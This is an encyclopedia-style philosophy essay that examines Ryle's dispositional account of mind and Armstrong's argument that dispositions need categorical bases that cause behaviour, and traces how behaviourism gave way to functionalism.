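# Armstrong's argument that dispositions need categorical bases, and the move from behaviourism to functionalism

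## Background: dispositions and the behaviourist account of mind

Behaviourism in the philosophy of mind is the view that mental states are behaviour or dispositions to behave. Gilbert Ryle gave the view its best-known form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that to call someone witty, vain or convinced that the ice will hold is to describe how that person acts and would act, without referring to a hidden inner episode. In the 1960s, David Armstrong and David Lewis kept the tie between mind and behaviour but objected that a disposition needs some actual state of the thing that has it. On their account, a mental state is an inner state that causes the relevant behaviour. Their proposal contributed to functionalism, which defines mental states by their typical causes and effects.

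### Fragility

Suppose a drinking glass stands in a cupboard for fifty years and is then melted down. It was fragile the whole time, even though nothing ever struck it. Fragility is a disposition, a property described by what its bearer would do in certain circumstances. A knock or a fall is the triggering circumstance, and breaking would have been the manifestation. The categorical basis is the state of the glass that would have been responsible for the breaking and that can be described without mentioning fragility. The usual candidate is the way the glass's molecules bond, which, like the fragility, was present for all fifty years.

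Crane (1995), in the *Introduction* to a published debate between Armstrong, C. B. Martin and U. T. Place on dispositions, traces much of the philosophical trouble with them to the possibility that they never manifest. If a glass never breaks, it is unclear what the word "fragile" describes about it now. Crane argues that a thing need not have manifested a disposition to have it, using an example from the philosopher Hugh Mellor. Safety precautions at a nuclear power station are based on the fuel's disposition to explode, and it would be absurd to think them groundless if the fuel never explodes.

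The simplest account of dispositions analyses them as conditionals. "x is fragile" means "if x were struck, x would break", and in general a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* entry attributes this account to Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. On Ryle's version, someone who calls a lump of sugar soluble is committed only to its dissolving if it is ever put in water, and does not report any present state of the sugar or any process going on in it. Part of the account's appeal is that it doesn't require speakers to know any chemistry, since people called things fragile long before anyone knew about molecules.

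The simple reading faces two kinds of counterexample, because the conditional can be true of something that lacks the disposition and false of something that has it. Martin devised the best-known cases in 1957 but did not publish them until 1994. In one, a device attached to a dead electrical wire senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live at that instant. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is now dead. In the other, the device works in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever a conductor touches it, as happens with a fuse. In Mark Johnston's example, a glass cup in thick packing is fragile even though it would survive a fall.

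Adding "in normal conditions" or "other things being equal" does not easily save the simple reading. Packing a cup is normal, and a clause broad enough to exclude every counterexample would reduce the claim to little more than "the cup would break unless it didn't". A few philosophers still defend some version of the simple reading, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most think the counterexamples refute it.

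Packing a glass cup differently can change the conditional matching its fragility from true to false without changing the glass or its molecular bonding. Such cases show that having a disposition differs from satisfying the matching conditional, but they do not show that fragility is the molecular bonding. Crane accepts that the two differ while leaving open whether anything non-dispositional underlies the disposition. The disposition may simply be a real property of the glass in its own right.

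Categorical properties are hard to distinguish from dispositions, because even properties that seem clearly categorical support conditionals. In Mellor's example, if someone correctly counted the corners of a triangular thing, the result would be three. So the fact that a property supports a conditional doesn't show that it is a disposition. The definition of a basis given above requires only that one can specify the state without mentioning the disposition it is supposed to explain.

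### Why behaviourists needed dispositions

An angry person with enough self-control may show nothing, so anger cannot be the same as shouting and clenching one's fists. Belief is even harder to equate with behaviour, since someone fast asleep still believes that the earth is round. The logician Rudolf Carnap wrote in 1938 that anger is not the same as an angry organism's movements, just as electric charge is not the same as the process of attracting other bodies. Crawford quotes the passage in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*.

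Behaviourists can use dispositions to tie mental states to behaviour without claiming that a person in a mental state must always be showing it. On this view, a silent person's anger consists in what they would do, such as lash out at one more remark or slam the door if nobody were watching.

The brittleness of glass is only a rough model for belief. Ryle pointed out that many dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. A hard object resists deformation, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who walks into it, and makes a ball bounce. Belief is similar. A skater may keep saying that the ice will hold, yet show doubt by staying near the edge of the pond, calling the children back from the middle and watching the life-belts. So no single sentence of the form "if this happened, the skater would do that" captures the belief that the ice is safe.

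In *Brains and Behaviour*, Hilary Putnam (1968) tried to show that pain need not be tied to pain behaviour at all. He imagined "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and bead of sweat, and who mention their pain, if at all, in a pleasant and even voice. To meet the objection that their children would still cry, he added that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' values. They all still feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone. Putnam held that pain is the normal cause of pain behaviour, much as a virus is the cause of polio's symptoms, and that a cause cannot be constructed out of its effects. Doctors who found patients with all the symptoms of polio but no virus concluded that these patients had never had polio, not that the word had changed its meaning.

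Putnam's super-spartans seem to refute a behaviourist who counts only overt behaviour. A behaviourist who relies on dispositions can reply that the adults say it takes a great effort of will to behave as they do, so perhaps they do have the disposition to wince, and their will stops them from wincing as packing stops a fragile cup from breaking. But if a super-spartan does not wince, and would not wince in any ordinary circumstances, the behaviourist cannot use either the behaviour or the simple conditional to explain what having the disposition amounts to. This leaves the question of what about the super-spartan makes the ascription true, and an inner state is the obvious candidate.

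### Carnap and Hempel's behaviourism, and Ryle's

Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, used spelling to distinguish two kinds of behaviourism. American "OR-behaviorism" is a research programme in psychology that addresses the problem of how to study the mind by objective methods. British "OUR-behaviourism" came out of the philosophy of language, particularly the idea that a shared vocabulary must get its meaning from things that speakers can observe together. On this view, mental words serve mainly to describe and account for what other people publicly say and do.

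Crawford argues that the label "logical behaviourism" covers two doctrines with little in common. Textbooks usually apply it to Carnap, Carl Hempel and Ryle alike, and describe all three as translating talk about the mind into talk about behaviour. Carnap and Hempel were logical positivists, who wanted the statements of every science to be publicly testable in physical language. Hempel's 1935 physical translation of "Paul has a toothache" included Paul's words and gestures, but also his blood pressure, his digestion and processes in his central nervous system. Nobody could work out Paul's blood pressure from the meaning of "toothache". The translations were correlations for scientists to discover, and they aimed to replace mental vocabulary with physical vocabulary.

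Ryle had neither aim. He analysed what people ordinarily mean, drawing on overt behaviour and leaving out the nervous system, and his analyses are full of mental words. The clown in *The Concept of Mind*, for example, trips on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. Ryle did not try to describe the tripping as mere movement, and he thought it a mistake to suppose that anyone had to.

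This affects whom Armstrong's argument targets. Carnap takes "Mr A is now excited" to mean that Mr A's body, and especially his central nervous system, has a physical structure characterised by a disposition to react in certain ways. His account already includes an actual inner state, and Crawford reads him as taking such states to cause the outward reactions. Someone who holds that dispositions need inner states can accept this. The argument targets Ryle, who thought that a statement about a disposition licenses inferences without reporting any such state.

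### From Ryle to functionalism, 1949–1972

The identity theory of U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart holds that sensations and other conscious experiences are brain processes, just as lightning is an electric discharge. On this theory, "sensation" and "brain process" differ in meaning but refer to the same thing, and discovering this required science.

Functionalism holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. One version identifies the mental state with the occupant of the role, the state that in fact plays it. Another identifies it with the property of being in some state that plays the role.

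The main publications came in this order:

- 1949: Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*.
- 1954: Place's "The Concept of Heed", which accepts most of Ryle's account but argues that attention and consciousness involve an inner process.
- 1956: Place's "Is Consciousness a Brain Process?", which argues that the answer is yes.
- 1959: Smart's "Sensations and Brain Processes", a defence of the same view against the objections then current.
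- 1963: Putnam's super-spartans, on Crawford's dating of the paper.
- 1966: Lewis's "An Argument for the Identity Theory".
- 1968: Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, which treats all mental states, beliefs included, as states of the brain.
- 1972: Lewis's "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications", which defines mental terms by their causal roles and which he had first read as a talk in March 1968.

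*The Two Davids and Australian Materialism* (Fisher 2022), which draws partly on Lewis's letters and undergraduate papers, departs from the usual history of a succession of rival schools. In that history, behaviourists defined mental words, and then identity theorists recognised that the question was one for science and discarded the definitions.

Place began as a follower of Ryle and continued to agree with him about most of the mind. He disagreed about concepts such as attending, observing and being conscious of something, but later called this criticism "relatively minor", since he still treated intelligence, knowledge, belief and motive as dispositional. Smart started out as more of a behaviourist than Ryle. As late as 1957 he published an article in which he preferred to treat reports of sensation as expressions, so that "I have a toothache" works rather like a sophisticated wince. By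 November of that year, after discussions with Place and Martin, he was defending Place's view in a paper at Cornell. He applied it only to sensations at first, and by Fisher's account he did not extend it to the rest of the mind until 1967.

Lewis spent 1959–60 in Oxford as a visiting undergraduate, with Iris Murdoch as his tutor, and wrote essays endorsing logical behaviourism. By March 1963 he was defending the identity theory in a letter to his former teacher Jerome Shaffer. In his 1966 paper he still credited behaviourism with discovering that the link between an experience and its typical occasions and manifestations is partly a matter of meaning. Armstrong, alone among the four, was never a behaviourist. He took the view seriously as a possible form of materialism, but rejected it because it leaves out the fact that mental states cause behaviour.

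Ryle's own position was also narrower than the textbook version. He did not think his treatment worked for sensations such as pains and tingles, and he acknowledged this as a shortcoming. His case was stronger for belief, knowledge, skill and character, which Armstrong and Lewis later identified with states of the brain.

If Fisher is right, the move from behaviourism to functionalism was more a revision than a change of subject, made by people who had held the earlier view or taken it seriously. They agreed with Ryle that mental concepts are tied to behaviour but disagreed with him about what a disposition is. That disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is whether a disposition needs a categorical basis, or whether a thing could be disposed to act in some way with nothing further about it to explain why. The second is whether the basis, if there is one, is what causes the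 manifestation, or whether the disposition also has a causal role. The third is whether the kind of basis matters. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, though the bases of their fragility are quite different. It is much harder to say whether belief is like fragility in this respect.

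## Ryle's view: disposition statements license inferences

Ryle could happily grant that glass has a molecular structure. What he denied is that people who call a glass brittle are reporting it.

Ryle began with a puzzle about unused abilities. A sleeping man can read French, and a dry lump of sugar is soluble. If every true statement ascribes an attribute to something, the sleeping man must have some attribute now that makes it true that he can read French, and it is hard to say what that attribute is. Ryle agreed that the world does not contain could-be happenings alongside the actual ones. He thought the old psychology of "faculties" had gone wrong by treating words for abilities as names of hidden agencies. But he traced the puzzle to the assumption that every true statement reports a fact about some object. An algebra textbook has plenty of content, though hardly any of its statements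 report facts of that kind.

### Inference tickets

Ryle used laws as his model for statements that license inferences. A law contains a word like "whenever" or "any" and names no particular thing. Someone who knows that long pendulums swing more slowly than short ones can see which of two pendulums is longer and infer which is slower. The law works like a season ticket, entitling its holder to move from one factual statement to another as often as needed. It also entitles the holder to explain one fact by another, and to bring things about by arranging the facts that lead to them. A student who can recite a law but cannot use it in any of these ways has not learned it.

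A disposition statement names an individual, such as this lump of sugar or John Doe, so it is not a law. But it is open in much the way a law is, since the lump would dissolve in any water, anywhere and at any time. Ryle therefore treated it as an inference ticket about one individual. Suppose someone hears Doe telephoning in French and concludes that he knows the language. Later Doe reads a telegram in French. "Doe knows French" licenses the step from "he read the telegram" to "he made sense of it" without a further premise. We can also use the ticket to make inferences about the past and to explain why Doe's reply to the telegram was sensible. It has practical uses too, since anyone who wants Doe to understand a message can write it in French.

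The ticket allows for exceptions, so nobody withdraws "he knows French" because Doe fails to answer while drunk or in a panic, or because he can't follow a technical treatise. A ticket can also expire, as when a piece of rubber loses its elasticity. Ryle thought the vagueness of "knows French" made it no less useful. The vagueness also gives his view some protection from the packed cup and the other counterexamples to the simple conditional, because a licence that ordinarily holds can survive a few failures. It is less clear how he could say which failures count without appealing to what competent speakers would excuse.

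Ryle's boldest claim is that disposition statements report no state of affairs, observed or unobserved. He imagined an opponent asking how "this wire conducts electricity" could be true of a wire carrying no current, unless some hidden process were going on in it. Ryle replied that the opponent must concede that people often know a wire conducts without having discovered any such process, and that discovering one would only entitle them to the predictions and explanations they already make. The opponent must also concede that the only evidence for the process is that those predictions and explanations succeed.

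Ryle denied that an inference from one fact to another requires an invisible tie between them, as a train requires rails. He accepted talk of a causal connection when doctors infer bacteria from a disease, but he held that discovering such a connection is just establishing a law, and so gaining a license to make the inference. If every sound inference required a tie, then the inference from "this inference is sound" to "there is a tie" would require a tie of its own, and so on without end.

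These replies work better against a hidden event than against a hidden structure. Scientists can study the bonding in glass without relying on the fact that glass breaks, and their findings support predictions that the word "brittle" does not, such as how a change in composition will affect the glass. Armstrong objected that treating disposition statements as inference tickets leaves them without truthmakers, things in the world that make them true, though Amie Thomasson has replied on Ryle's behalf.

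### Many kinds of manifestation, and "mongrel categoricals"

Smoking is a disposition with one kind of manifestation, and the verb "smokes" describes both the habit and the act. Being a grocer has many manifestations, such as weighing tea, selling sugar and wrapping butter, but we have no verb "to groce" that covers them. Likewise, a solicitor drafts wills and defends clients, and it would be silly to conclude that he must also perform a separate activity of solicitoring in private. Ryle thought philosophers had reasoned this way about belief. They never caught anyone in the act of believing, so they supposed that the act took place in private.

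For Ryle, believing that the earth is round is more like being a solicitor. Reciting the sentence doesn't prove that someone believes it, any more than the skater's assurances about the ice prove his belief. Reciting it isn't necessary either, because someone who drew the obvious inferences, and who spoke, imagined and acted accordingly, would convince people that he believed it even if he never recited the sentence to himself. Ryle compared such a belief to the pride of the heroine in *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to show this pride through what the heroine did, said, thought and felt in many situations, because no single reaction amounts to that kind of pride.

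So no finished list of conditionals can replace a statement like "she is proud" or "he believes the earth is round". Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, points out that such a statement may still be purely dispositional, as long as each attempt to spell out part of it yields only more conditionals.

Some mental statements also report something that is happening, as "She is driving carefully" does. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen a runaway donkey but is ready for one. This readiness would show in what the driver did if the donkey came, and it already shows in how the driver talks and handles the controls on an empty road. Ryle called statements like this "mongrel categoricals". They report an event and also license predictions about what else would happen. "Categorical" here is the logician's word for a statement that says something is so, with no "if", and is unrelated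 to categorical bases.

A migrating bird need not differ aerodynamically in its flight from one that is merely flying south. Someone who says the bird is migrating reports the same flight but also places it in a larger pattern, and so expects the bird to keep going. In a passage that Alston quotes, Ryle likewise describes "minding what he was doing" as both an explanatory report and a conditional prediction. Careful driving does seem to involve more than turning a wheel. On Ryle's account, the extra element is a set of truths about what the driver would do, so we need not suppose a second, inner performance.

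### Two answers to "why did the glass break?"

We can say that a glass broke because a stone hit it, or because it was brittle. Both explanations are right, but Ryle held that they use "because" in different senses. The impact was an event that caused the breaking. Brittleness is not an event, and to call the glass brittle is to state a law-like proposition about it: if anything struck or twisted it sharply, it would fly into pieces and not stretch or evaporate. The impact satisfies the "if" part and the breaking satisfies the "then" part, so the breaking is what one should have expected.

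Ryle argued that explanations by motive are of the second type. "He boasted from vanity" means that the man boasted on meeting a stranger, and that this fits the law-like proposition that whenever he finds a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. It does not mean that a pang of vanity caused the boast.

Ryle had several arguments for this reading. If motives were inner pangs, nobody could discover anyone else's. Even if the boaster reported a pang just before he spoke, any of the many other things happening at that moment might have caused the boast. Yet people do discover one another's motives. They look at how a man behaves on other occasions to find out whether he left a well-paid post for a humble government job out of patriotism or to avoid military service. The pangs also don't seem to exist. A student who works at symbolic logic out of interest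 feels no regular twinges of interest, and even if he did, he would still be working from interest between them. A stronger interest would also bring sharper and more frequent twinges, which would distract him more from the logic.

On this view, the action still has a cause. In another of Ryle's examples, a man passes his neighbour the salt out of politeness. His politeness does not explain why he passed it just then, any more than brittleness explains why a glass broke at ten o'clock. He passed it then because he heard his neighbour ask, or saw the neighbour's eye wander over the table. Ryle thus explains the action by a cause, usually a public event, and a disposition that makes the response unsurprising, and his explanation has no place for an inner cause.

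The weak point in Ryle's view is the claim that a motive is a disposition. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, takes up Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 objection that a man can boast from vanity once without being vain. People also act out of character. And the trait depends on the motive, since a generous person is someone who has acted from generosity often enough. Alvarez agrees with Ryle that a motive is not an inner event but rejects his claim that it is a disposition. Drawing on Alan White and Anthony Kenny, Alvarez holds that a motive is a pattern that makes an action intelligible. To say that someone acted from revenge is to say that they wanted to harm a person who had harmed them and believed that this action would do it.

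Donald Davidson made a related point, which Alvarez quotes. Ryle's own proposition about the vain man mentions what the man wants, which is admiration, and what he thinks will win it, so the explanation of the boast relies on a desire and a belief. Ryle could answer that these are further dispositions, but we can then ask whether they are inner causes.

Place questions a different premise, that a cause has to be an event immediately before its effect. Philosophers who speak of "dispositional causes" count a window pane's brittleness among the causes of its shattering. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, also holds against Ryle that dispositions explain causally, but agrees with him that ascribing a disposition does not pick out an internal state. These objections leave Ryle's contrast between the stone and the brittleness intact, but his conclusion that only the stone gives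 a causal explanation depends on a narrow view of causes.

### The regress argument

A different theory of inner causes says that an action is intelligent because an act of thinking came before it and guided it. Ryle called this the "intellectualist legend". According to the legend, a cook must recite the recipe inwardly before cooking, and a chess player must run over the rules and some tactical maxims before moving. He first objected that this is often untrue to experience. Witty people cannot state the rules by which they make jokes, and people reasoned well long before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. His main objection runs as follows:

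1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, what to do.
2. Considering what to do is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So the agent can consider intelligently only by first considering how to consider, and that requires an earlier act of the same kind, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of prior acts, so nobody could ever act intelligently. But people do, so the supposition is false.

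The regress arises both in choosing a rule and in applying it. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man needs to think of a suitable moral principle rather than a cooking recipe, and that already takes good sense. Applying a principle also takes good sense, since a soldier can accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a poor general. Ryle used a similar argument against "volitions", the inner acts of will that supposedly make bodily movements voluntary. If a volition is itself voluntary, it needs an earlier volition. If it is not, someone who pulls a trigger cannot help willing to pull it, and it is absurd to call the pulling voluntary.

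The argument works against inner acts that people perform well or badly, but not against inner states or processes that nobody performs. The firing of a nerve cell is neither clever nor stupid, so it needs no clever act before it. Someone who holds that such processes cause intelligent behaviour can therefore accept every step above.

A defender of the legend might try to use this gap to argue that skilled people follow rules tacitly, without considering them. Julia Tanney, in her critical essay for the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, responds by comparing a gifted chef who has never used recipes with a beginner who cooks from a written version of the chef's dishes. The beginner can misread the recipe, or read it correctly but misapply it. If the chef follows the same recipe "tacitly", nothing would count as misreading it, so Tanney concludes that the comparison with following a rule breaks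 down. This is a good reason not to describe whatever goes on in the chef as rule-following, but it gives us no reason to think that nothing in the chef causes the cooking.

### Following an argument or a game of chess

Two people watching a chess match see the same pieces move, but only the one who knows the game can tell a clever move from a blunder. On the theory Ryle opposed, this spectator infers hidden operations in the player's mind from the visible moves, much as someone who sees a railway signal move might infer that a lever has been pulled in the signal-box. People can check the second inference by visiting the signal-box, but on this theory nobody can visit another person's mind. Each of us could inspect only our own mind, and would have to generalise from it to people who behave very differently from us. It would follow that nobody has ever understood another player's move or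 a proof by Euclid. Ryle rejected the theory because schoolchildren do follow Euclid's proofs.

This argument assumes that we can infer an unobserved cause only from a correlation we have already observed. Physicists inferred the existence of atoms on other grounds, so an opponent can reject the assumption. Ryle's positive account of understanding does not depend on it.

That account makes understanding a part of knowing how. Ryle held that performing and understanding are different exercises of one competence. Someone who follows an argument is alert for mistakes, as its author was, and can tell a relevant objection from an irrelevant one. A person who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie one, but also to spot what a pupil did wrong or to work out where the error in a bad knot came in. The spectator need not be as good as the performer, since a person can recognise genius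 without having it. The spectator also need not be able to explain anything in words. A sailor boy may see at once that a knot is wrong and be unable to describe the right one.

Understanding therefore comes in degrees. A person either knows or does not know that Sussex is an English county, but an ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's strategy. A single success is weak evidence of understanding. In another of Ryle's examples, a drunk chess player makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. To decide whether this was luck, the spectators consider whether most of his other moves break the rules, whether he would make this move again in the same position or applaud it in another player, and whether he could describe the threat it met. Ryle thought that a modest variety of such evidence usually settles the matter beyond reasonable doubt, and that no further question remains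 about a hidden process of understanding. Wittgenstein also treated understanding as close to an ability, though Kenny later distinguished an ability from the physical structure that underlies it.

### Whether Ryle was a behaviourist

Ryle predicted that readers would call his book behaviourist, and he thought the label would do no harm. Place takes this as the nearest Ryle came to accepting the label, and applies it to him without hesitation. Place means the British, linguistic kind of behaviourism, and he counts the analysis of dispositions as conditionals among Ryle's achievements.

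Tanney denies that Ryle was a behaviourist in any current sense. Critics usually charge that he tried to translate statements about the mind into conditionals about behaviour, and failed because the list of conditionals never ends and keeps mentioning other mental states. Tanney replies that Ryle made both points about the conditionals himself, as the example from Jane Austen shows. He also wrote freely of silent monologues and tunes running in the head. Tanney reads him as reminding philosophers that people settle disputes about whether someone is vain or wants something mostly by pointing to what the person says and does. If the truth always lay in a hidden cause, these everyday judgments would be guesses. Tanney thinks this counts against functionalism as well as against Descartes, because the brain state that occupies a causal role is in practice just as hidden as a soul.

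The worry about guesses seems overstated, since people can reliably recognise many things by their effects without knowing what produces them. But Ryle's text supports Tanney's reading better than it supports the translation story.

Owens also rejects the label, because Ryle's dispositions include dispositions to think and feel as well as to behave. Rowland Stout, whose view Owens discusses, calls his own view behaviourism and defends it by appealing to teleological dispositions, roughly dispositions to do whatever serves a certain end. Ryle's vain man, who does whatever he thinks will bring him admiration, comes close to having such a disposition.

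Much of this dispute is about a word, but Alston identifies a problem that remains whichever label one prefers. Ryle made claims about mental concepts, such as that to call someone skilful is to say what they can and would do. He then moved without argument to claims about mental states themselves, such as that a skill "is not a happening at all". This move is justified only if a state that people pick out with dispositional words can have no other features. Even if the inference-ticket account is entirely right about what people say, a statement that contains only conditionals may ascribe a state that is also something going on inside the person.

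## Armstrong's argument from dispositions to inner causes

Alston left open whether a person who has a disposition is also in some actual state that accounts for it. Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), argued that there must be such a state and that it causes the behaviour. He criticised behaviourism in the fifth chapter and proposed in the sixth that a mental state is a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour".

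That definition sounds like Ryle's. Someone who is apt to shout is disposed to shout, so readers could fairly wonder what Armstrong had added. He answered in a section titled "Distinction between our view and Behaviourism: the nature of dispositions". He agreed with Ryle that beliefs and desires are dispositions, but disagreed about what a disposition is. He called his theory "Realist" and Ryle's "Phenomenalist". Phenomenalists about material objects hold that to talk about a table is to talk about the experiences people have or would have of it. Similarly, a phenomenalist about dispositions holds that a glass's fragility consists in what it does and would do when struck, and in nothing further about the glass.

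### The steps of the argument

Armstrong wrote in continuous prose, but his argument breaks down into seven steps:

1. An object can have a disposition at a time when it is not manifesting it.
2. Something about the object at that time must make this so.
3. That something is a non-dispositional state of the object, its categorical basis.
4. When the triggering circumstance arises, this state causes the manifestation.
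5. The disposition is this state.
6. Mental states are states of a person apt for bringing about behaviour.
7. So mental states are inner causes of behaviour.

Steps 1 to 5 closely match Robert Cummins's summary in *Dispositions, states and causes* (1974). On Cummins's reading, step 5 identifies a particular disposition in a particular object with the state underlying it, so this glass's fragility is its molecular bonding. The dry biscuit's fragility can be a different state, so the biscuit is not a counterexample.

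Ryle accepted step 1, since the sleeping man in his example can read French, but he rejected step 2 because he held that disposition statements report no state of affairs. Mellor (2015), in *Truthmaking vs Physicalism*, accepts step 2 and agrees with Armstrong that beliefs and desires cause actions. He rejects step 3, holding that a disposition can be a real state without having a non-dispositional basis. Philosophers who reject step 5 usually grant that there is a basis and that it does the causing, but they take fragility to be the further property of having some such basis. Owens thinks that disposition ascriptions explain causally but, unlike Armstrong, denies that they work by picking out an inner state with a particular causal role. Place, and Smart until 1967, accepted inner states for sensations but not for beliefs, so they would have restricted step 6.

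If "bringing about" means causing, step 7 follows from step 6 alone. Armstrong needed the first five steps because Ryle would agree that a vain man is apt to boast, but deny that this reports either a state or a cause. Those steps block that reply, but only for mental states that are dispositions. Armstrong titled another section of his book "Belief is dispositional, but perception is an event". Noticing a red ball happens at a particular moment and doesn't need a trigger to manifest it, so Armstrong had to defend step 6 for perceptions and passing thoughts in some other way.

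### The rubber band

Armstrong's main example in support of step 2 is a rubber band. Someone applies a certain force to the band several times, and each time it stretches one inch. We say the band is disposed to stretch one inch under that force. We also say it would have stretched one inch if the same force had been applied at some other time, perhaps noon yesterday, when nobody was pulling it. Armstrong asked what entitles us to say this.

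A realist can answer that some state of the band made it stretch on the earlier occasions, and that there is every reason to think the band was still in that state at noon. Given the laws of nature, a band in that state stretches one inch under that force. The phenomenalist denies that the disposition requires any such state, and so can appeal only to the fact that the same band stretched on other occasions. But the same band can have different properties at different times, as it does when its rubber perishes.

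The phenomenalist might reply that the band's structure hadn't changed by noon, so its dispositions probably hadn't either. Armstrong thought that the phenomenalist had no right to this reply. Someone who says that a disposition doesn't require a basis has to treat the correlation between them as something people discover. They would have to observe the band's structure and its unmanifested dispositions separately, but nobody can observe what a band would have done. Armstrong concluded that the phenomenalist should be sceptical about every disposition except while it is manifesting.

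This conclusion seems too strong. Ryle could say that we work out what the band would have done at noon the same way we work out what it will do tomorrow, by generalising from the occasions when someone pulled it. The realist also has to generalise, by assuming that the band's state lasted until noon and that the laws of nature held then. People who know no chemistry can make the prediction, so it cannot depend on knowing what the basis is.

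Still, people don't rely only on a band's past tests. They stop expecting a band to stretch properly after a summer on a windowsill, even if it passed every earlier test, and they expect an untested band from the same packet to stretch. In both cases they go by what the band is like, not by which band it is. This makes sense if bands stretch because of some feature that one band can lose and another can share. So the example supports step 2 fairly well, but it gives less support to step 3, since the feature could itself be dispositional, such as a tendency of the long molecules in rubber to coil up again.

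Armstrong conceded that he could imagine a band that responded differently to the same force on different occasions with no relevant difference in its state. But he thought that, to that extent, we could no longer speak of the band's dispositions. He therefore held that a basis is part of what we mean by a disposition.

Others thought that bases were something for science to find. Wright (1971), in *Dispositions and Anti-Realism*, discusses an objection by L. Stevenson, who called the claim that every dispositional property has a basis a "plausible empirical hypothesis". Wright tried to show that the claim is more than this, and one of his arguments uses a case of Michael Dummett's. Dummett imagined someone insisting that Jones, who is dead and never met danger in his life, either was brave or was not. This person must believe in a fact about Jones that might never have left any evidence.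 Dummett thought such a belief would be blind, and that it made little difference whether the fact concerned a spiritual mechanism or a physiological one.

Wright replied that the insistence is correct, because "either he was brave or he was not" is a truth of logic, and that bases explain why it holds, since Jones either had the basis of bravery or lacked it. This reply depends on there being a definite answer about Jones, and Wright himself allowed that it is not absurd to doubt this for traits of character. Having a basis also might not settle whether Jones was brave, because his brain could have been such that he would have faced a storm at sea calmly and run away from a dog.

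Wright eventually half accepted Stevenson's objection and thought that little depended on it. But it matters for Armstrong's argument, because step 2 is a claim about what must be the case. If bases are only a well-supported hypothesis, Armstrong may still be right that beliefs have them, but he would not have shown that Ryle misunderstood what it is to have a disposition.

### Truthmakers and Thomasson's reply

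Armstrong also argued for step 2 by asking about truth instead of evidence. In a 1969 paper, he held that every contingent truth, meaning one that could have been false, has a truthmaker. He said he had learned from C. B. Martin to ask for truthmakers.

A glass that stays in the cupboard and never breaks can still be fragile. No actual breaking makes it true that the glass is fragile, and a merely possible breaking is not something in the world. Armstrong concluded that the truthmaker is an actual state that the glass is in while it is fragile.

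As with the rubber band, this argument supports step 2 better than step 3. Ian Thompson, in Generative Science's *Objections to Dispositional Bases*, accepts that the world contains nothing beyond what is actual, but takes "actual" to mean existing now. A thing can exist now and still be irreducibly dispositional in some respect. Thompson adds that Armstrong later recognised that his arguments did not settle whether the bases are themselves dispositional.

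Armstrong used the demand for truthmakers against Ryle in the preface he added to his book in 1993, and again in 2004. He complained that Ryle never said what makes disposition statements true, and so left dispositions to "hang on the air". Thomasson, in *A Materialist Reconception of the Mind*, thinks this complaint misses the point of Ryle's inference tickets. Someone who asks which part of the world a ticket describes has already assumed that it describes something. Thomasson suspects that Armstrong couldn't see language as doing anything except describing, and so thought talk about the mind had to describe either immaterial states or physical ones.

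Thomasson illustrates the alternative with an example from Wilfrid Sellars. A tie salesman says a tie is green, and then, more cautiously, that it looks green. Sellars suggested that with the second remark the salesman is only avoiding a commitment about the tie's actual colour, in case a customer takes it outside and finds it is blue. Some philosophers have instead taken the remark to report a green item in his mind, which would be awkward for a materialist. If Sellars is right, nobody needs to find a place in the brain for such an item. Thomasson suggests that talk of belief may also serve to justify what people do, and not merely to predict it. She cites Kristin Andrews's evidence that people appeal to beliefs and desires most often when they explain their own behaviour or want to present an action favourably.

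Thomasson is right that the complaint begs the question against Ryle, but her reply does not explain why "sugar is soluble" licenses good predictions and "sand is soluble" licenses bad ones. A railway company makes a ticket valid by issuing it, but nobody can make sand dissolve by issuing a different licence. So some difference between sugar and sand must explain why one licence is good and the other bad, whether or not either statement describes that difference. Ryle could accept the chemists' account of the difference and add only that it is not what "soluble" means.

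Belief talk can be descriptive even when people use it to justify actions. "He thought the gun was unloaded" excuses a man only if he really did think so. Ryle would say that his thinking so consists in how he would have acted and what he would have said, but then we must ask again what makes those claims about him true.

Armstrong can therefore give up the claim that every disposition statement describes a state and still ask what makes some inference tickets reliable. He would then be asking for an explanation, and would need a further argument to show that every disposition has one.

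### Ordinary language and common sense

Armstrong also claimed some support from ordinary language, because people often seem to identify a disposition with its basis. In 1969 he wrote that it is "linguistically proper" to say that brittleness is a certain sort of bonding of molecules. Fisher finds this appeal out of place in a philosopher who thought that metaphysics should not take its conclusions from how people talk. The appeal is also weak on its own terms, because a chemist can just as properly say that the bonding *explains* the brittleness, which suggests that they are two things.

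Armstrong can argue for step 6 more directly from common sense. People ordinarily think that their beliefs and desires cause their actions. Mellor goes to the Free Press, his local pub, because he wants lunch and believes that the pub is open. He thinks that the desire and the belief cause him to go, "as they certainly seem to". They are not the only causes, since he must also be able to walk there. In J. L. Mackie's terms, the desire and the belief are each an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the action. The belief alone would not have made Mellor go, and something else might have made him go, but in the circumstances he would not have gone without it.

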